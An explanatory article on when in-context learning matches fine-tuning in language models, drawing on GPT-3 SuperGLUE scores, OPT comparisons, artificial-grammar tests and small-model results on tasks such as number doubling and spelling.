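# When in-context learning matches fine-tuning on the same task, and why its accuracy varies so much between tasks

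## The two ways of learning from examples, and what counts as a match

A language model can learn a task from worked examples in two ways. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights. The two methods are equally accurate on some tasks, but on others one is more accurate by tens of percentage points, even with the same model and examples. The accuracy of in-context learning alone ranges across tasks from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

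The reasons matter for cost because, where a prompt does as well as training, nobody has to pay for training or keep a separately trained copy of the model for each task. They also matter for testing, because someone who tests a model only by prompting needs to know how much more ability further training could bring out.

### Tokens, weights and pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and treats each digit as a separate token, so the number 354 is three tokens.

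The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities it outputs. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 494 million weights, and GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. Pretraining is the long first phase of training that gives the weights their values. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia.

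The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. By the mid-2020s some models had windows of hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, which could hold many more examples.

### Sixteen pairs in the prompt

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested several ways of teaching Qwen2.5-0.5B to double a number. They were mainly interested in having a stronger model edit the weights directly, but they also ran in-context learning and fine-tuning for comparison. Of their 189 pairs of numbers, they used 16 as examples (such as 177 → 354, 62 → 124 and 104 → 208), 30 to choose training settings and the other 143 for the test.

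For in-context learning, each pair becomes two short lines of text, such as "Input: 177" and "Output: 354". The prompt lists the sixteen pairs, then a new number, say "Input: 85", and then "Output:" with nothing after it. It never states the rule in words. The model computes probabilities for the next token, as it did in pretraining. Skianis and Likas used greedy decoding, which appends the most probable token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the model answers correctly, it outputs a space followed by the digits 1, 7 and 0, and a scoring script marks the line as correct.

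Written as a formula, in-context learning uses the probability

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₆, y₁₆, x; θ₀)

where the xᵢ and yᵢ are the example inputs and answers, x is the new input, y is a possible answer, and θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, which do not change. For an answer of several tokens this is a product: the probability of the 1, times the probability of the 7 after the 1, and so on. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a general version in which the prompt may also carry an instruction and the prediction is whichever candidate answer scores highest. That fits multiple-choice tasks directly. For number doubling the candidates are too many to score one by one, and greedy decoding is a cheap substitute.

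Each example in the prompt is a shot. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a few-shot prompt usually has up to some dozens, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or more. Zero-shot scores need a little care because some zero-shot prompts describe the task and others don't. Those in the GPT-3 experiments described it in words, but the one used by Skianis and Likas contains only "Input: 85" and "Output:", which doesn't show that the number should be doubled. The model usually copies the input.

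### Sixteen pairs in the weights

Fine-tuning takes the same pairs one at a time, or in small batches, without the others in view. The text is now only "Input: 177" and "Output:", and the question is how much probability the model gives to the correct continuation, 354. The loss turns this into a penalty: minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model gives the three digits probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. If training raises all three to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3. Over all sixteen pairs,

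L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

and each training step moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Skianis and Likas used a common refinement called Adam, which adapts the step for each weight. They computed the loss on the answer tokens only, so the model was not trained to predict the inputs. They tried four learning rates with up to 80 steps each, checked accuracy on the 30 spare pairs every ten steps, and kept the best version.

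At test time the prompt holds the new number and no examples. The probability that counts is

p(y | x; θ₀ + Δθ)

where Δθ is the total change that training made to the weights. Both formulas depend on the same sixteen pairs. In-context learning has them in front of the semicolon, as text that the model must process again with every prompt. Fine-tuning has them behind it, in the weights, where they persist after the examples themselves are gone.

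Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and for a large model that is expensive. The developer needs memory for the training bookkeeping of every weight and ends up with a complete new copy of the model for each task. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

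If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, sometimes as low as 1 or 2. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the pretrained weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the matrices that LoRA commonly adapts is 896 by 896, or about 803,000 numbers. At rank 4, B and A together have 7,168. Skianis and Likas applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the model's 24 layers, which at rank 4 means training about 270,000 numbers. These change 22 million of the model's weights, because the product BA changes every entry of the matrix it is added to.

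Using LoRA on GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They found LoRA as accurate as full fine-tuning, or more so, on the four model families they tried. Many comparisons of fine-tuning with in-context learning therefore use LoRA, but it restricts what training can change, so a result for LoRA may not hold for full fine-tuning.

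### When two accuracies count as equal

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on items that appeared neither in the prompt nor in training. In-context learning and fine-tuning match on a task when their held-out accuracies, measured with the same model and the same examples, differ by no more than the measurement error.

That error has at least two sources. One is the size of the test. With 143 test items and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be about 3 points too high or too low by chance. Another is the choice of examples, since a different sixteen pairs can lead to higher or lower accuracy. Skianis and Likas repeated everything with three random splits of the data. On number doubling, the standard deviation between splits was 3.5 points for in-context learning and 0.4 for full fine-tuning. On a related task, adding seven to a number, it was 19.8 points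 for full fine-tuning, so a single run of that experiment would be very weak evidence about whether the methods match.

The two methods can also match when both are inaccurate. If a model guesses on a yes-or-no task with either method, both score about 50%, which counts as a match. On number doubling, in-context learning in Qwen2.5-0.5B gets most answers right, but fine-tuning scores nearly 20 points higher. How accurate in-context learning is on a task is therefore a separate question from whether it matches fine-tuning. Missing knowledge, for example, may make a task hard for the model with either method, lowering both scores without creating a gap. A gap has to be explained by something that affects the two methods differently.

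### The GPT-3 results

The puzzle goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper tested the model on a wide range of language tasks using only prompts, with no weight updates, and compared its scores with those of fine-tuned systems. The clearest comparison uses SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks chosen to be hard for models of the time (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). GPT-3 got 32 examples per task.

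GPT-3's scores on two of the tasks, COPA and WiC, were at opposite extremes. In COPA, the model reads a sentence and picks which of two alternatives is its cause or effect. In one item, the sentence is "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and the possible causes are that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In WiC (Word-in-Context), the model reads two snippets containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both, as with "board" in "Room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Guessing gets 50% on either task. GPT-3 scored 92.0% on COPA, close to the best fine-tuned system, and 49.4% on WiC.

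| Task | What it asks | GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (F1) | Fill in a missing name from a news story | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC (F1) | Mark each proposed answer about a paragraph as true or false | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| WSC | Decide to whom or what a pronoun refers | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
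| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a text implies a claim, three options | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE | Judge whether a text implies a claim, two options | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning twice | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

*Test scores in per cent, from Brown and colleagues. F1 is a score that combines how many of the given answers are right with how many of the right answers are given.*

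The 2.8-point gap between GPT-3 and the best system on COPA is 14 questions out of 500, about as large as chance could produce. The 26.7-point gap on WiC is far too large to be chance. The contrast is even odder with BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model, which GPT-3 beat by 21 points on COPA but trailed by 20 on WiC.

Results varied more outside SuperGLUE. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt reached 71.2%, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 36.5, while the best fine-tuned model scored 89.1. The examples also helped much more on some tasks than on others. They raised GPT-3's accuracy from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, another question set, but only from 88.3% to 88.6% on the original Winograd pronoun puzzles.

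Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC and none worked well. They suspected a general weakness at comparing two pieces of text, which would also affect RTE and CB. WiC has remained difficult for prompted models. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families on a newly built version, with no examples in the prompt, and found a mean accuracy of 67.7%. They attribute part of the difficulty to the question not specifying how fine a difference in meaning should count. Listing the word's possible senses in the prompt raised the mean to 71.9%.

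We can't tell from the GPT-3 scores whether in-context learning matches fine-tuning in the sense defined above. The fine-tuned systems were different models (the leader on COPA was T5, with 11 billion weights), and they had learned from whole training sets instead of 32 examples. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3. Hu and colleagues later did, and got 85.4% on RTE, 16 points above the few-shot score. On MNLI, a task of the same kind with three possible answers, fine-tuning reached 89.5%, compared with 40.6% from six examples in the prompt. These comparisons use the same model, but fine-tuning still had far more examples to learn from.

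*Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) allows a comparison on COPA and WiC within one type of model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Prompted without any examples (zero-shot), the model got 82% on COPA and 51.3% on WiC. Fine-tuned, it got 80.0% and 75.2%. Zero-shot prompting doesn't test in-context learning, but the results suggest that the contrast between the two tasks wasn't just a side effect of comparing GPT-3 with other people's models.

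## How to compare in-context learning and fine-tuning fairly

In the GPT-3 results, the prompted and fine-tuned systems were different models and had learned from different numbers of examples. Either difference alone could determine which method does better, and so could less visible choices, such as how long the fine-tuning runs or how the experimenters pick its settings. Published comparisons have reached opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement seems to come from choices like these.

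### Unequal models

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples per task, the same numbers GPT-3 had received in its prompts. Across nine datasets, including COPA and WiC, T0 reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3, which is 16 times larger. The training method, (IA)³, keeps the original weights fixed and learns only vectors that scale the model's internal activations.

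The smaller model's win is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it seems, because T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on a large mixture of other tasks. Before the new training, it scored 66.9% with no examples, slightly above GPT-3 with examples. The new training added 5.5 points. We don't know whether a prompt could have added as much, because T0's accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues put examples in its prompt. They suspected that the cause was the earlier training, which used only zero-shot prompts. The study shows that a fine-tuned T0 beat a prompted GPT-3 with about a thousandth of the computation per answer, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare within one model.

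Liu and colleagues tested only on items of the same kind as the training examples. Researchers also disputed which method is more accurate on out-of-distribution items, which come from a different source than the training examples. Awadalla and colleagues found in-context learning more accurate on such items. Si and colleagues did too, but they compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller.

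*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) tested both methods on the same models, seven sizes of Meta's open OPT family from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each method got 16 examples, and every run was repeated with ten different draws. The examples came from RTE and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether a text implies a claim. The out-of-distribution items came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to reveal whether a model relies on shared words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences use the same words.

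| Fine-tuned OPT model | Lead over in-context learning in the same model (RTE / MNLI) | Lead over in-context learning in the 30B model (RTE / MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 / 0 | −11 / −7 |
| 350M | 1 / 0 | −9 / −7 |
| 1.3B | 2 / 1 | −8 / −5 |
| 2.7B | 3 / 1 | −8 / −6 |
| 6.7B | 12 / 9 | 2 / 3 |
| 13B | 11 / 8 | 3 / 4 |
| 30B | −2 / 0 | −2 / 0 |

*Difference in average out-of-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, from Mosbach and colleagues. The first task named is the source of the 16 examples; a minus sign means in-context learning was more accurate.*

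The right-hand column compares a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one and reproduces the older result, with in-context learning ahead by 5 to 11 points. When the models are the same size, that lead disappears, and fine-tuning is ahead by about 10 points at 6.7 and 13 billion weights. However, fine-tuning's 12-point lead at 6.7 billion probably reflects in-context learning doing no better than guessing. With RTE examples, in-context learning had the same average on HANS in all five models up to that size, which suggests that none of them had learned anything useful from the prompt.

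On ordinary test items, Mosbach and colleagues found that in-context learning and fine-tuning performed similarly, and that both sometimes failed. On a third task, spotting duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the baseline of always giving the more common answer, and most prompted models scored below it. Out-of-distribution results were much the same for a second model family, Pythia. Fine-tuning matched in-context learning at one model size and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the other four.

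### Examples, epochs and settings

Unequal numbers of examples may partly explain why BERT-Large did so much better than GPT-3 on WiC, since BERT-Large had learned from the whole training set. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight version of T0 on as few examples as GPT-3 had, it scored 87.0% on COPA and 56.0% on WiC. T0 is a different model from both, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that fine-tuning needs far more than 32 examples to outperform in-context learning on WiC.

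An experimenter can also give fine-tuning plenty of examples and still train badly. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) wrote problems with a hidden shortcut, such as a long sum in which one complicated bracket is always multiplied by zero. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 1,600 problems of each type, and separately put up to 32 problems in the prompt. In-context learning did better in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, with at most one fiftieth of the examples.

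Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object that Yin and colleagues trained for only one epoch (a single pass through the examples). Some of the scores do suggest that training went wrong. On true-or-false expressions, fine-tuning lowered Qwen1.5-7B's score from 71.9% to 41.7%. Yin and colleagues had anticipated the objection and plotted one model's accuracy during training, which stopped rising after about 100 of the 200 steps. But the learning rate was decreasing over that period, which tends to flatten the curve by itself.

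The number of epochs alone isn't a good measure of whether a model was trained enough, though. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 epochs on 16 examples, so each model processed 640 examples in total, fewer than in Yin and colleagues' single pass. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that with 5,000 examples, the task score stopped improving after about two epochs. It would be more convincing to try a range of learning rates and training lengths and show that accuracy levels off with the best settings, but Yin and colleagues describe only one schedule.

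Trying several schedules creates a different problem, because choosing well among them takes labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers routinely made such choices using large held-out sets, which a user with only a few examples wouldn't have. The problem applies to the wording of prompts as much as to training settings. When they made these choices using only the few examples, they did slightly better than picking at random and much worse than with the held-out set.

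The number-doubling experiment has a mild form of this flaw. Fine-tuning used 46 labelled pairs, including the spare pairs that Skianis and Likas used to choose training settings, while in-context learning used 16.

In Mosbach and colleagues' study the effect is larger. They saved many versions of each model during training and chose one to test. Only the largest models did well on HANS when they chose the version most accurate on ordinary items, but much smaller ones also did well when they chose by accuracy on HANS itself. They conclude that fine-tuning is the better method out-of-distribution at 30 billion weights. That conclusion seems to rest on choosing by HANS accuracy, because the two methods are level in the table above, where they chose by accuracy on ordinary items. They found that 50 HANS items would be enough to choose a good version, but that is three times the number of examples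 in the main experiment, and a user who had them might do better to train on them.

Liu and colleagues were more careful in one respect, because they applied the same recipe to every task, but they had developed it on the smaller version of T0 by checking accuracy on the same nine datasets. Their cleaner result is on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test answers. The fine-tuned T0 scored 75.8% on RAFT, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3.

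### Leaked answers and incomparable scores

Public test items may appear in a model's pretraining text. Developers can filter out exact copies, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review that paraphrased items and datasets derived from the original benchmark get past such filters. A leak raises scores, but not necessarily by the same amount for both methods. If a few examples in the prompt were enough to bring out memorised answers, fine-tuning would have little to add, and the two methods would match on that test but not on new items.

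Comparing losses instead of counting right answers, as some studies do, can also be misleading. The losses of a prompted model and a fine-tuned one come from different weights and different text before the answer. For example, a prompt full of numbers makes any number more probable as the next token, right or wrong. This lowers the loss on numeric answers whether or not the model has worked out the rule. A lower loss for one method is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the task better that way.

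### A test with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues tried to remove all of these flaws at once. They gave both methods the same training strings from artificial languages of their own, so the models were unlikely to have seen the test items before. They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. The six languages combined two grammars with three alphabets. The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of training strings, from 1 up to 1,024, and used another 1,024 strings for testing.

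A toy grammar, much smaller than theirs, is enough to show how the test works:

S → X Y or Y X

X → a b or a c b

Y → d d or d e

Each arrow means "replace the left side with one of the options on the right", and each option has probability one half. For example, replacing S with X Y, then X with "a b" and Y with "d e", produces the string abde. The grammar allows eight strings, including acbdd and deab. The learner sees some of these strings but not the rules.

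For fine-tuning, Ghosh and colleagues trained all the weights on the strings for up to 50 epochs and used the best epoch. For in-context learning, they put the same strings in the prompt with separators between them, as in "abdd; deacb; acbde;". They tried five settings for how many times to repeat the list and used the best one. They gave no instruction in either case.

They then made invalid strings by editing valid ones. For example, deleting the d from abde gives abe, which the grammar can't produce. Some edits produce another valid string, as when inserting a c after the a gives acbde, so they used a parser to remove them. Their main results come from the strictest version of the test, in which each invalid string is one edit away from a valid one.

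Next they computed the model's loss on every valid and invalid string, as an average per token. A model that has learned the language should give valid strings the lower loss. The summary figure is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the share of all valid–invalid pairs in which the valid string has the lower loss:

AUC = (number of pairs with loss(valid) < loss(invalid)) / (number of all pairs)

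Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3, and three invalid ones have losses of 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible valid-invalid pairs, all except 1.3 and 0.9, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

If switching from fine-tuning to a prompt adds 1.0 to every loss, the average loss on valid strings more than doubles, but the AUC is still 0.89 because the order hasn't changed. This is why Ghosh and colleagues consider the AUC comparable between the two methods. A bias cancels out only if it leaves the order of the strings unchanged, so their further claim that any bias from the prompt or the model cancels out isn't quite right. A prompt might well favour some strings over others for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

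### What Ghosh and colleagues found

After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, all 18 models passed an AUC of 0.99, and model size made little difference. But the best epoch varied widely, with a median of 7.5 for the Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3, so a fixed short training run would have made Llama-3 look much worse than it was.

In-context learning varied far more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average AUC by family was 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, 0.77 for Llama-2, 0.69 for Gemma, 0.64 for OPT, 0.61 for Pythia and 0.59 for Llama-3. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better. For example, Llama-2-7B scored above 0.75, but the later Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6.

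These averages can't be fairly subtracted from 0.99, because they come from at most 32 strings and the fine-tuning figure comes from about 512. Ghosh and colleagues stopped at 32 because that was the most that every model could hold. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models of about 7 billion weights, and the gap usually grew with more strings. The two methods were close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Longer prompts don't appear to close the gap. Models with long context windows received up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, but their loss on new strings stopped improving well before that point.

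Ghosh and colleagues kept a grammar's rules fixed and wrote its strings in digits, Latin letters, or tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning worked with all three, while in-context learning varied more and did worst on the rare tokens. Changing the tokens had a larger effect than switching between the study's two grammars. So at least some of the variation in in-context learning between tasks comes from how common the symbols were in pretraining, regardless of how hard the rule is.

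The out-of-distribution test used new languages made by changing one to five rules of the grammar, and the models got no further teaching. The two methods were about equal, and both did well only on the language with a single changed rule. It isn't obvious that a good learner should do better. Suppose the toy grammar is changed so that Y may become "e d" instead of "d e". The string abed is now valid, but it is an error to anyone who has learned the original language. HANS is different because its questions have right answers under the same task that the examples illustrate. The similar scores on altered grammars therefore don't contradict the leads for fine-tuning in the OPT models.

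Ghosh and colleagues also ran their test on MNLI, where fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both familiar and unfamiliar genres of text. They suspect that leaked data affected the results, because Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models with both methods and was released six years after the dataset. This is weak evidence of leakage, since the same model also came first at in-context learning on one of the artificial languages, which it can't have memorised.

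The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only context-free grammars, and other kinds of formal language might give different results. They searched for the best epoch but not for the best learning rate or batch size. They used only full fine-tuning, so LoRA might behave differently, and they left out instruction-trained models. They gave the two methods equal data but not equal computation, and the study doesn't explain why in-context learning varies so much between models. They also tested no model with more than 13 billion weights. They expect the gap to remain in larger models because fine-tuning should improve as well, but fine-tuning's AUCs on this test are already above 0.99, which leaves it almost no room to improve, so any gain in in-context learning would narrow the gap.

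### From string probabilities to ordinary accuracy

Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks depends on the same kind of comparison as this test. A model answers an MNLI question correctly when it gives the right label a higher probability than the wrong ones. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the right one of "Yes" and "No" was more probable, with the same prompt and weights for both words, so anything that raises or lowers the two words equally also cancels out there. Ghosh and colleagues' criticism that this measure isn't comparable between methods therefore seems misplaced.

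With open-ended answers, the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a model that should double 85 gives 170 a higher probability than 171 or 17, but gives 85 the highest probability because it tends to copy the input. If it did this on every problem, it would score perfectly when the correct answer is compared with near misses, but its accuracy would be zero.

The AUC also pools all the strings, while accuracy compares answers to one question at a time. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for English. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of closely matched pairs, but when the researchers pooled the sentences, the AUC stayed at or below 0.75 under all five ways of computing the score. Pooling causes trouble because a sentence's probability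 also depends on how likely anyone is to say such a thing. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Artificial strings have no meaning, so they avoid that problem, but a model may still assign higher probability to some digit sequences because of its pretraining. Fine-tuning can remove this bias, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. A low AUC for in-context learning could therefore reflect the bias as well as a failure to find the rule. An AUC of 0.78 also does not mean 78% accuracy.

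Using meaningless strings also limits how far the result generalizes, because it excludes the model's useful knowledge along with leaked answers. On a task like COPA, the model has already learned a good deal about causes and effects in pretraining, and tests on artificial languages don't show how much that knowledge helps when the model is prompted.

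## Results with a few to 150 examples, task by task

Two studies, from December 2025 and November 2026, compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on tasks where knowledge from pretraining can help. With 16 to 30 examples, the two methods' average accuracies were often close, but on individual tasks one or the other frequently led by 10 points or more.

### Six simple tasks with 16 examples

Skianis and Likas tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on six tasks: doubling a number, adding seven to a number, giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense, and translating an English word into French. Each task had 16 example pairs, used either in the prompt or for training, and a test set of 114 to 190 other items.

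Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tried a rank-one update. It has the same form as a LoRA correction with r = 1 but changes a single weight matrix, so it trains only about 5,800 numbers.

| Task | In-context learning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (rare → common) | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 90.5 ± 1.8 | 90.0 ± 2.8 | 90.7 ± 3.2 |
| Capital (Uruguay → Montevideo) | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 88.6 ± 2.3 | 88.0 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 4.5 |
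| Past tense (feel → felt) | 93.8 ± 2.2 | 93.5 ± 1.4 | 93.3 ± 1.2 | 92.5 ± 1.7 |
| French (cold → froid) | 86.8 ± 0.4 | 79.3 ± 1.8 | 75.2 ± 6.6 | 73.6 ± 4.1 |
| Doubling (62 → 124) | 80.6 ± 3.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 99.1 ± 1.1 | 98.8 ± 1.5 |
| Adding seven (61 → 68) | 83.9 ± 3.2 | 67.4 ± 19.8 | 81.7 ± 0.4 | 86.3 ± 1.7 |
| Average | 89.3 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 88.2 |

*Test accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B in per cent, with the standard deviation over three random splits of the data, from Skianis and Likas.*

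The averages are within 3 points of each other only because fine-tuning's large lead on doubling offsets its losses elsewhere. Without doubling, in-context learning averages 91.0%, compared with 83.9% for full fine-tuning and 85.6% for LoRA. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced a clear winner. In-context learning closely matches all three kinds of training only on the past tense task.

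On capitals and French, all three kinds of training score 7 to 13 points below the prompt, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one training method alone. For French, a shortage of examples seems to be part of the cause. When Skianis and Likas added about 28 French word pairs per split, written by their stronger, weight-editing models, LoRA's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.9%, still 4 points below the prompt with its original 16 pairs.

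The gap on adding seven is much less certain. Full fine-tuning got 71.5% on the first split, and the standard deviation implies that it got roughly 45% and 85% on the other two. With the same examples, LoRA scored 82% and the rank-one update 86%, both with little spread and about level with the prompt. So full fine-tuning's average is probably low because training every weight on 16 examples is unstable, not because fine-tuning is generally weak on this task.

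Doubling is the only task where every kind of training clearly beats prompting, by 18 or 19 points. But this gap doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of prompting. In a separate experiment, Skianis and Likas put the 16 doubling pairs and the 16 past-tense pairs into one prompt, without marking which was which. Accuracy on doubling was 94.9%, compared with 80.0% on the same split when the prompt had only doubling pairs. The increase removes most of the gap, though it comes from a single split and they don't discuss it.

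With 16 doubling pairs in the prompt, Llama-3.2-1B scored 83.4%, while Qwen3.5-0.8B and Mistral-7B both scored 100%, so fine-tuning could not improve their accuracy on this task.

The two methods can also get different items right even when their accuracy is equal. When the prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a wrong answer, the fine-tuned versions gave the same wrong answer only 13 to 18% of the time.

### From one example to 32

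Skianis and Likas also varied the number of examples, on slightly smaller test sets.

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context: opposite | 30.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| In-context: capital | 60.2 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| In-context: past tense | 67.9 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| In-context: French | 72.0 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
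| In-context: doubling | 9.4 | 24.0 | 50.3 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| In-context: adding seven | 14.1 | 29.2 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| In-context, average | 42.4 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, average | – | – | 68.1 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| LoRA, average | – | – | 70.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Rank-one update, average | – | – | 77.3 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

*Test accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B in per cent, from Skianis and Likas. They did not train on fewer than four examples.*

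With two examples, accuracy on capitals, the past tense and French is already within 5 points of its level with 32. Accuracy on the arithmetic tasks starts near 10% and keeps improving until about 16 examples. In a test with two examples per task, in-context learning would therefore look excellent at French and poor at doubling, but most of that difference is gone by 16 examples.

With four examples, full fine-tuning averages about 10 points below prompting. It is 3 points below with 16 examples and 1 point above with 32. The crossover point, the number of examples beyond which fine-tuning is more accurate, is therefore somewhere around 32 for these averages, although a 1-point lead is too small to be sure. With 16 examples, fine-tuning is already far ahead on doubling but well behind on capitals, so the average is a poor guide to any one task.

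The 30 spare pairs also helped fine-tuning throughout. Adding them to the prompt would probably have changed little, since going from 16 to 32 examples raised the in-context average by only 0.3 points. Training on them might have helped more, since full fine-tuning gained 4 points over the same range.

### Spelling and other tasks in a larger model

Skianis and Likas chose seven tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 14 times as many weights. Several of the tasks are about the letters in a word. The model doesn't receive the spelling directly, because a token often covers several letters. They left out full fine-tuning, which would have needed about 120 gigabytes of memory.

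| Task | In-context learning | LoRA | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 99.8 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Change of naming style (gate_unit → gateUnit) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Roman numerals (CCIX → 209) | 98.9 | 98.7 | 86.4 |
| Positive or negative film review | 96.0 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Word length (cheese → 6) | 85.7 | 52.8 | 85.2 |
| Last letter (cheese → e) | 68.5 | 77.5 | 84.5 |
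| Pig Latin (cheese → eesechay) | 43.7 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

*Test accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in per cent with 16 examples and one split of the data, from Skianis and Likas.*

Results differ across the three spelling tasks. LoRA and the rank-one update both beat the prompt at finding the last letter but lose to it at Pig Latin. On word length, the rank-one update matches the prompt while training far fewer parameters than LoRA, which is 33 points behind. This gap probably has more to do with LoRA's settings than with the task, because Skianis and Likas tried only the learning rates and training lengths they had used on the small model.

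These figures are less certain than the earlier ones because they come from a single split, with only 142 items in each spelling test. The 14-point and 18-point leads on Pig Latin are fairly convincing, but LoRA's 9-point lead on the last letter could disappear on a different split.

The choice of tasks also favours prompting. Skianis and Likas dropped a task that asked for a word backwards, because in-context learning got only 14% right at 7 billion weights and 36% at 14 billion. They say their findings don't cover tasks that the model can't do in context. Fine-tuning might do much better on such tasks, for example if it could teach Qwen2.5-7B to reverse a word.

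### When the wording of the prompt changes

The fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B were trained only on examples labelled "Input:" and "Output:". When Skianis and Likas replaced these labels with "Q:" and "A:", average accuracy over the six tasks fell to 56% for full fine-tuning, 60% for LoRA and 48% for the rank-one update, while in-context learning stayed at about 89%. On five other wordings, such as "85 =" and "The input is 85. The output is", the fine-tuned models averaged between 17% and 30%, compared with 80% for in-context learning.

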